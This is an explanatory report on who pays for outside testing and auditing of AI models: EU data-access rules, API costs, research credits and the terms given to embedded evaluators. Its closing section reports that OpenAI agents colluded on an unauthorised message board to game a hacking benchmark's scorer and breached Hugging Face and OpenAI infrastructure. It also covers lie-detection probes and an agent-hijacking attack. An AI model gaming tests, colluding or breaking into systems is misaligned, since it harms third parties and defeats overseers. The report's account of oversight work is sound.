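*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires each applicant for vetting to belong to a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose who funds the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Of the three people in the invented request, the university researcher is the only obvious candidate. The journalist would need a position at a research organisation, and the commercial auditor could not sell the results as a private report.

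The regulation's rules on applications and access do not set a price or allow the company to charge one. Several provisions suggest that access should be free. According to the regulation's recitals, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing data, though they may justify stricter security and confidentiality conditions. If the company wants mediation after a regulator rejects its objections, it must pay the full cost.

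The regulator will sometimes decide that researchers should work in a secure computing environment, where they can analyse the data but not take it away. The operator of that environment must show that researchers have enough computing power for their project. This standard is more useful than "adequate" because it depends on what each study needs. The provision does not say who pays for the computing, so a university could have to pay part of the bill.

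Delay may be a bigger obstacle than fees for many researchers, since a popular model may well have a successor by the time the process ends. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, and can take longer in justified cases. If the company asks for mediation, the parties have 20 working days to start it and up to 40 more to finish. These steps can add up to 140 working days, or about six and a half months, not counting the regulator's review of the company's objections.

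### The decision against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for failing in its duty to give researchers access to public data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, list four failures that the Commission found. X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications poorly, limited the amount and duration of access, and banned researchers from collecting public data themselves.

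X had 90 working days to fix this, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan in which X promised free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions and "appropriate volumes of data". X also agreed to state in its terms that they do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from the site). It has six months to carry out the plan and must submit to an independent audit. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall.

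The €120 million fine is not final. X announced in February 2026 that it had challenged the fine in court, according to Proto Thema's *To Χ ασκεί έφεση κατά του προστίμου των 120 εκατομμυρίων ευρώ*. In September the United States asked to join the case on X's side, and the EU said it was ready to defend the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

The case is a useful precedent on fees, but a limited one, because charging researchers was not itself one of the four failures and the promise of free access binds only X. Another company could argue that it must give researchers access but may charge them a modest fee. That would be risky, because the Commission has now accepted free access as part of a remedy, and the company would have to explain why its researchers should pay when X's do not.

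X weakened its case for secrecy by selling the data. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that it charged $5,000 a month for equivalent access, and argue that data any paying customer can buy cannot be too sensitive for vetted researchers. A similar argument would apply to an AI developer that sells queries to the public but refuses them to a researcher on grounds of secrecy. The argument does not extend to internal test data, which developers do not normally sell.

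Bekavac and Palmieri also show that free access can be of little use. They used test accounts to record the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed users during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts that users had seen. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sends to a user's browser. Meta allowed 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a few viral posts could use them all.

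The same could happen with free access to an AI model. A developer could waive every charge and still limit evaluators to a few hundred queries, or hide the model's chains of thought. Measure 3.5 specifies what evaluators must be able to see, but its only protection against low query limits is the word "adequate".

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). OpenAI had put the number of people using ChatGPT's search function in the EU at about 159.1 million a month, more than three times the threshold for designation. The additional duties that come with designation, including data access for researchers,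 apply from January 2027.

It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer from the model alone or search the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the search function is covered, but that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. If the Commission accepts that argument, researchers could ask for data on conversations that don't use web search.

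Article 40(12) may be of limited use to people studying ChatGPT because there is much less public data to collect than on a social network, where millions of posts are public. Most of what ChatGPT writes appears only in private conversations. Researchers can create their own data by asking the chatbot questions, but then they again face usage limits and the price of queries.

Vetted access under Article 40(4) is more promising. The delegated regulation lists pre-launch tests of new features as an example of data that researchers may request. A vetted researcher studying risks to elections or media diversity might therefore ask OpenAI for the results of its tests on how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries are drawing readers away from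 news sites.

A request for the whole 600-page file would be harder to justify. The data must be necessary and proportionate to research on the systemic risks that the Digital Services Act covers, which relate to the service that people use. Tests of whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon might qualify as a matter of public security, but tests of whether it could escape its developer's control during internal use probably would not. The university researcher could reasonably hope to get part of the file for free if the regulator accepted her case and OpenAI failed to narrow the request.

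## What it costs to test a model from outside

Few outsiders have a right to the test data behind an evaluation report, so most who want to check a report must query the released model themselves and pay for every answer. The journalist, the university researcher and the commercial auditor in the invented request could each get the 600 pages for free and still have to pay this access fee to check whether the pages are accurate.

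### How to estimate the bill

A rough formula for the cost of an evaluation is:

tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

Tasks are the questions or assignments in the test. Repeats are the number of times the model attempts each one, since its answers may vary between attempts. Text the model reads and text it writes have different prices, so the evaluator calculates the cost of each and adds them.

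OpenAI's newest models went on sale on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same $8 and $40 for the company's most capable generally available model. OpenAI listed a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50 in September.

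Suppose the researcher runs a small evaluation to check a claim that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. She writes 500 requests and sends each one five times, which makes 2,500 runs. If each request is 300 tokens long and each answer 700, the model reads 750,000 tokens and writes 1.75 million. On Astra, she pays $6 for the tokens read and $70 for the tokens written, a total of $76.

For a large test, suppose an outside evaluator gives an agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) 100 hacking tasks and lets it try each one five times. Agents usually reread the whole record of their work at every step. If an attempt takes 100 steps and the record grows steadily to 80,000 tokens, it averages about 40,000 tokens and the agent reads about 4 million per attempt. If the agent also writes 30,000 tokens, then at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written,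 one attempt costs $33.20 and all 500 cost $16,600.

| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Small test: 2,500 short answers | Large test: 500 agent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.95 | $208 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $19 | $4,150 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $76 | $16,600 |

These are full list prices, and discounts can greatly reduce the larger bill. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from an earlier step. In the example, all but 80,000 of the 4 million tokens are repeats, so an attempt on Fable 5.2 would cost about $2.62 and the whole test about $1,300, excluding a small surcharge for storing the text. An evaluator whose software did not use this feature would pay more than 12 times as much for the same result.

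Batch discounts help with the smaller test because its 500 requests can all be sent at once. They suit an agent poorly, since it needs the answer to one step before it can take the next. An Anthropic rate card for the previous Fable model priced batch processing at half the standard rate, and OpenAI's September list also had half-price tiers.

List price alone is a poor guide to the total cost. Astra and Fable 5.2 have identical prices per token, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Fable's on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. OpenAI was comparing its own model with a rival's, and the comparison used Fable's maximum reasoning setting, which tends to be expensive. Still, the gap is wide enough that evaluators should do a short trial run before requesting a budget.

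### What published evaluations have cost

Researchers have begun to publish what they spend on testing. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software bug-fixing test. A single task cost between $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 on a high setting. Testing one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800.

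Longer tests cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) draws on a public leaderboard where one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of three leading models, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. At $1,000 a pass, five passes on each of three models would cost $15,000.

The system around the model also affects the cost. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of whether AI systems with several users respect privacy, cost $182 to run with a single agent and $876 with a coordinator managing several agents. Those totals include fees for the models that graded the answers, which the formula above leaves out. None of the published totals covers the researchers' time.

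Amounts like these are trivial for a developer but not for a university department. The University of Oxford's *API access* offers its researchers up to $50 over six months to try OpenAI's models, after which they must buy more credit. That would pay for the small test above twice on Sol, but not once on Astra. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs make independent and academic benchmarking prohibitive and favour private firms with more capital, such as Artificial Analysis. This seems too pessimistic for tests with short answers, since a researcher could pay for many of them herself, but it is fair for long agent tests on several leading models.

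Some researchers have avoided paying by the token. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to see how agents adapt to them, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each. It estimates that paying by the token could have cost around ten times more. However, subscriptions have usage limits and add the company's own tools and instructions to the model, so the evaluator is testing a product rather than the bare model.

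Another option is to run less of the test. *PACE* (2026) predicts an agent's score on a long benchmark from selected short questions, for less than 1% of the full cost. Its average error is below 4%, and it ranks two models in the right order about 85% of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing between products but less so for applying safety thresholds. If a developer's rules require stronger safeguards at a score of 40%, a predicted 38% doesn't establish whether the model has reached that threshold. A prediction based on ordinary skills could also miss a dangerous behaviour that earlier models never showed.

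*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a public repository where researchers deposit evaluation results in a common format, in some cases with the cost and running time. A journalist can use it to avoid paying for a test if someone has already run that test on the right model and deposited the results.

The cheapest check is to look for flaws in the test tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 at an average of about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500. At that rate, checking 60 hacking tasks would cost about $36. An outsider can do this only if she has the tasks. If the developer keeps them private, she has to write and run a substitute test, which may cost hundreds of times more and still leaves the original unexamined.

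### When extra queries can replace deeper access

Outside testers can buy queries to a model, but usually not access to its internals. Goyal and colleagues measured in experiments how far one can make up for the other. Small neural networks, called probes, acted as the auditors, and a probe's size represented the auditor's computing power.

Access ranged from the model's answer alone, to the raw score or word probabilities behind it, to the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal calculation), starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of query count and access level 64 times with different random seeds and looked for combinations that produced equally good audits. Where many queries with shallow access matched few queries with deep access, an auditor could use more queries in place of deeper access, or the reverse.

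| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Catch a developer who reports the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a language model's lies | 4 open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

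The classifiers in the fairness task gave yes-or-no answers about invented people described by five numbers, one of which marked their group. The probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' average predictions. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A large probe with 100 queries estimated the gap quite accurately from the answers alone. Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs, because the gap is a difference between two averages of those outputs.

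For this kind of audit, cheap queries are nearly as good as unrestricted access. An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot that screens job applications accepts one group more often than another. If acceptance rates are around 50%, she needs about 5,000 applications from each group to reduce the standard error of the difference to one percentage point. With 300 input tokens and 700 output tokens per query, the 10,000 queries would cost about $304 on Astra. A developer that waived this fee would remove most of the obstacle to the audit.

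Goyal and colleagues tested whether probes could catch a developer who swaps honest responses for false but plausible ones. They measured the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that the probe always rates a false response as more suspicious than an honest one. Probes that saw only the model's answers stayed at about 0.50, however many queries they had and however large they were. Averaged over the other settings, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

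Even free queries would not help an auditor who suspects this kind of cheating but sees only the model's answers. With deeper access, extra queries improved the probe's results, but the benefit levelled off at around 100 per model. For this purpose, a developer's offer of $1,000 of credit in place of raw scores would be worthless, while a modest query allowance with deeper access would be valuable.

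Lie detection falls between these cases. Goyal and colleagues used conversations from Liars' Bench, a public collection in which researchers had labelled each reply as honest or a lie. In the training examples, the models lied because they were instructed to. On average, access to one hidden layer raised the probes' score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, probes scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 conversations and one layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, they scored 0.98.

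If the developer refuses an auditor access to that one layer, she therefore needs 30 times as many conversations to build a lie detector that is still slightly worse. For short answers on Astra, this raises the cost from $3 to $91, which hardly matters. If the same ratio held for the agent attempts above, at $2.62 each, the cost would rise from about $260 to about $7,900.

How well extra conversations make up for missing access also varies by model. Probes that saw only the text of replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Extra conversations could make up for missing layers on Mistral's model, but not on average across the four models. Accepting credits in place of access might therefore be a fair deal for an evaluator on one model and a poor one on another, and nobody would know which without testing first.

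Spending more on training data can even make a probe slightly worse at detecting new types of lie. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other types, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a harmful question. For probes that could see hidden layers, adding more conversations of the original type usually lowered the score on the new types a little, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of one type of lie. An evaluator with $1,000 to spend on lie detection should probably buy conversations that cover more types of lie before buying more of the same type.

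The figures can't be used as prices for real audits. Even the lie detection task, the only one with large models, used benchmark conversations, and a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues recommend that auditing rules set access, data and computing power together for each objective, which Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice does not do.

### Research credits

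Developers voluntarily offer free or subsidised access, mostly as API credits. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* lists credits of up to $1,000, valid for 12 months on any publicly available OpenAI model. The credits are for research on responsible deployment, risk reduction and effects on society. Applicants must be affiliated with an academic institution, another research organisation or a nonprofit. OpenAI particularly invites early-stage researchers and people with limited resources.

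A credit of $1,000 would cover the small test on Astra 13 times, or a median run of one agent on eight benchmarks with $200 left over. It would cover less than half of the $2,627 cost of repeating the experiments in *EvalDetectBench*. The credit is therefore much better suited to studying how a model answers questions than what it does as an agent, and much of the concern about dangerous abilities is now about agents.

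Anthropic also gives API credits to researchers working on AI safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program*. The credits cover its standard models, but not the web version of Claude or any unreleased model. Voluntary schemes like this are awkward because the company under examination decides which questions about its models deserve support.

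Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed the policies of six developers and interviewed researchers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They concluded that companies acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection ran credit schemes at the time, and the report did not list one at Google or Midjourney. Applications took about four to six weeks to review, and the criteria were somewhat unclear.

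The same report describes a US National Science Foundation pilot programme that distributes computing and API credits from companies to researchers based in the United States. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety, so the foundation, though independent, could not pass them to the people most likely to find fault with Anthropic's models.

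### Free ChatGPT for scientists

OpenAI's largest giveaway, *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, has a different purpose. It offers up to 200,000 researchers worldwide free access to ChatGPT. The latest round opened on 23 November 2026 and offers 50,000 grants, first come, first served. Each grant pays for ChatGPT Plus for one researcher and up to two collaborators.

The programme began in July, smaller but with more generous terms. Participants then got access roughly equal to the $200-a-month Pro plan and could bring in four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). More than 13,000 people applied in the first wave, and OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced a lottery for the first 10,000 seats. About 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by mid-November, according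 to NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026).

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits eligibility to research faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years in one of seven fields, including biology, physics and computer science. Lawyers, sociologists and political scientists who study AI cannot apply, even if they work at an eligible university. Doctoral students can take part only as collaborators.

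The scheme is meant to help scientists use ChatGPT in their work, and its terms neither forbid nor protect research on ChatGPT itself. A computer scientist could reasonably describe a study of the model's refusals as academic research, but she would be working in a chat product with usage limits, and OpenAI reserves the right to study how participants use their accounts. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what participants type, which matters to anyone who wants to keep test questions out of training data.

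| Scheme | What it gives | University researcher | Journalist | Commercial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research credits | Up to $1,000 for the API, for 12 months | Yes, on suitable topics | Only through a research body or nonprofit | Unlikely |
| Anthropic research credits | Credits for the API, standard models only | Yes, on topics that Anthropic prioritises | Unclear, would need a safety research project | Unclear, would need a safety research project |
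| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months | Yes, in seven science fields | No | No |

The journalist is in the worst position, because she has the weakest case for using any of the schemes, although she has the strongest claim to be acting for the public. The auditor can at least add the cost of queries to a client's bill. The practical options for both are to pay the list price or work with someone at a university.

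### Rules that limit testing

An evaluator who can pay for access may still lose it for violating the developer's terms of use. Safety tests often consist of trying to make a model do something forbidden, and a developer cannot easily tell a researcher doing this from a criminal. Harrington and Vermeulen cite earlier work which found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of public-interest researchers. Midjourney closed several paid accounts that researchers were using to test whether its image generator would infringe copyright, and did not refund them.

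In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised not to take legal action against people who did security research in good faith. Harrington and Vermeulen could not tell whether any of the six extended such a promise to safety research, such as getting a model to produce harmful text. They recommended clear legal protections, subsidised API access and fast appeals for researchers whose accounts are suspended. The retaliation clause in Measure 3.5 now gives some of this protection to evaluators whom a signatory accepts, but not to researchers who simply buy credits and start testing.

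Developers now rely more on filters that change what the evaluator receives. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that detect many questions about cybersecurity and biology. In most Claude applications, Anthropic passes flagged questions to one of its less capable models, but API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard left out nine of the 122 tasks when it scored Fable 5.2, because a fallback model had worked on them. An outsider who paid for a hacking test on Fable without noticing the switch could publish a reassuring score that belonged to a weaker model.

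Anthropic lets security teams and life science researchers apply for looser safeguards through verification programmes. The credit scheme for researchers grants no exemptions, so a safety researcher who receives free credits would probably have to apply for looser safeguards separately. OpenAI has also tightened its rules. It acknowledged that the cyber safeguards in GPT-6.2 may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

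Specialised models can cost more or come with tighter limits on use. In September OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Cyber at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, more than three times the promotional rates then charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. It restricted its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to approved internal research by organisations in its trusted-access programme. That condition would be hard to reconcile with an outside evaluation meant for publication.

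Ordinary customers can publish their results more easily than evaluators of unreleased models, who may need the developer's approval first. The benchmark studies above used paid API access or subscriptions and reported both scores and costs. But customers have difficulty keeping their test questions confidential from the developer. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so the company can see an evaluator's questions before she publishes her findings.

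Since 2024, paying customers have also lost one form of deeper access, fine-tuning. Harrington and Vermeulen found that many developers sold it through their APIs. Evaluators use it to test whether a little extra training would bring back abilities that a model normally hides or refuses to use, and Charnock and colleagues treat it as part of the state of the art for outside evaluation. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users.

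## Who pays for an audit and who may read it

People who test a model from outside pay the developer for their queries. In an audit, the developer may instead pay the auditor, or supply computing and office space while someone else pays the salaries. Readers usually pay nothing for the finished report, but the developer may have removed some of the evidence or limited what the auditor could examine.

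In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised closer audits by embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access inside the company similar to an employee's. The terms they have since agreed with evaluators differ considerably, and the access is often narrower than promised.

### Who pays

Anthropic pays directly for its partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and is paying because neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of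 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the contract. Faculty is much smaller and could lose a large part of its evaluation work if it wrote a critical report. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets that standard, but it is less clear whether Faculty does.

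Listed companies pay their own financial auditors, so it is not unusual for the audited company to pay. But financial auditors follow standards that other people write, and regulators inspect their work. AI auditors don't yet have either check.

Some evaluators avoid a financial conflict of interest by refusing payment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no money from OpenAI for a six-week assessment due to start in early December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and workspace. Transluce can't lose a fee by criticising OpenAI, but it still relies on OpenAI for these resources.

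An evaluator that refuses fees needs other money to pay its staff, usually from donors. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donors can also have a stake in an evaluator's findings. A foundation with much of its money in AI shares, for example, could lose heavily if a damning report hurt the industry, so readers need to know who an evaluator's donors are as well as its clients.

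Governments can also pay for audits. Public employees at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK institute test OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. A government tester's salary does not depend on pleasing OpenAI, but developers can refuse testing because the agreements are voluntary. Anthropic, for example, declined to give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before release.

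Nobody yet pays AI auditors from a pooled levy. New York's levy on large developers comes closest, but from 2027 it will fund a regulator, not audits. If auditors were paid from a pooled fund, they would not risk losing fees by reporting bad findings, provided that the companies paying into the fund did not choose the auditors.

Who chooses an auditor can affect its independence as much as who pays it. Anthropic and OpenAI both pick their reviewers, which worries experts quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published in The Indian Express. An evaluator that takes no fee may still want the developer to invite it back, because access helps it attract staff, donations and public attention.

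### From contract to reader

Transluce's pilot is a good example of how an audit report reaches the public, because the lab has published the pilot's terms. Under the contract, Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model exploits the measure that its training rewards). Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.

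OpenAI approves each member of the team and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI calls the approved members "embedded assessors".

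thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms under which Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's logs. If it found no logs and OpenAI wouldn't confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

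OpenAI then gets the draft. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Disagreements go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings.

The restriction that harms the public most is that Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. A developer's newest and most capable models are usually internal at first, so the people best placed to warn about them can warn only the company and its board. Customers may already be using a model by the time the public is allowed to read about it.

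OpenAI's principles for assessors allow time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules, because publishing it doesn't put anyone at risk.

Readers of the final version cannot see what was redacted, so some evaluators state whether the missing information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In October 2025, METR read the complete version of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the redactions in the public version were on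 balance justified. These statements are useful, but readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement of what is important.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text.

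According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic is withholding the architecture from METR because METR also works with other companies and Anthropic fears leaks. The METR team works in isolation for the same reason, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer people at METR can check the team's reasoning.

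Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

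These terms came out of a dispute. A Reuters story in The Indian Express cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

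| Evaluator | Access | Who controls the published text |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, internal tests and transcripts | Transluce, subject to redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
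| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, subject to redactions and to the rule on staff interviews |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR and Goodfire as the other two assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will publish some findings but report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and in that respect its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

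Critics argue that the programme falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

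OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, but that does not explain why its terms are tighter than those Anthropic gave METR a month earlier. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, so readers might discount the magazine's tone, but Transluce's and Apollo's own accounts of their terms support its main points.

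### Who owns the findings and the working papers

The person who writes a report normally owns the copyright in it, unless an employment contract or other agreement provides otherwise. Owning the copyright does not by itself give permission to reveal the facts in the report, so an evaluator could own the copyright and still breach its contract by publishing the report.

Working papers include notes, test logs, interview records and drafts. In financial auditing they usually belong to the auditor, as England's Court of Appeal held in *Chantrey Martin v Martin* (1953), though the auditor still owes its client confidentiality. AI evaluators may not even possess their working papers. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on equipment that OpenAI provides, so many of their records may stay on OpenAI's systems.

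If the 600 pages in the invented request were an evaluator's working papers, paying for the 20 hours of staff time would not be enough, because the evaluator would still need the developer's permission to release anything confidential. The commercial auditor could offer to do a new audit instead, but it would need access from the same developer.

A court can sometimes force disclosure, because parties to American lawsuits can demand relevant documents from each other and from third parties. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro. Judges often seal trade secrets in documents produced this way, so a newspaper might not see them even if California did.

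Measure 7.4 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include in their Model Reports any available reports by the outside evaluators who tested the model before release and by outside reviewers of the company's security. This applies only as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Including a report does not mean that the developer endorses it.

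The measure helps evaluators because it lets the AI Office read their work without giving the developer control over publication. It probably does not override a contract, so an evaluator who has agreed to seek the developer's written approval, as OpenAI's published contract excerpts require, may still have little control over publication. The measure covers finished reports but not working papers. Its main benefit to the three requesters is that a public authority, which has to answer requests for documents, may receive a copy of the report.

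### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented outside investigation at a developer followed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test made up of hacking challenges. Some challenges seemed impossible, and many agents tried to trick the automated scorer, sharing ideas on an unauthorised message board. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts and seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026).

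beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three outside researchers as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. They had seven agreed questions to answer and at first only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

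The investigators' report, on the website of Redwood Research, mostly covers 7 to 13 July. It excludes earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The public therefore got an outside account of what the agents did, but no outside opinion on whether OpenAI responded properly.

The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of its API credits. That is 400 times the maximum under OpenAI's credit scheme for researchers, and about $22,000 per person-day on site. They needed so much because there was far more material than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

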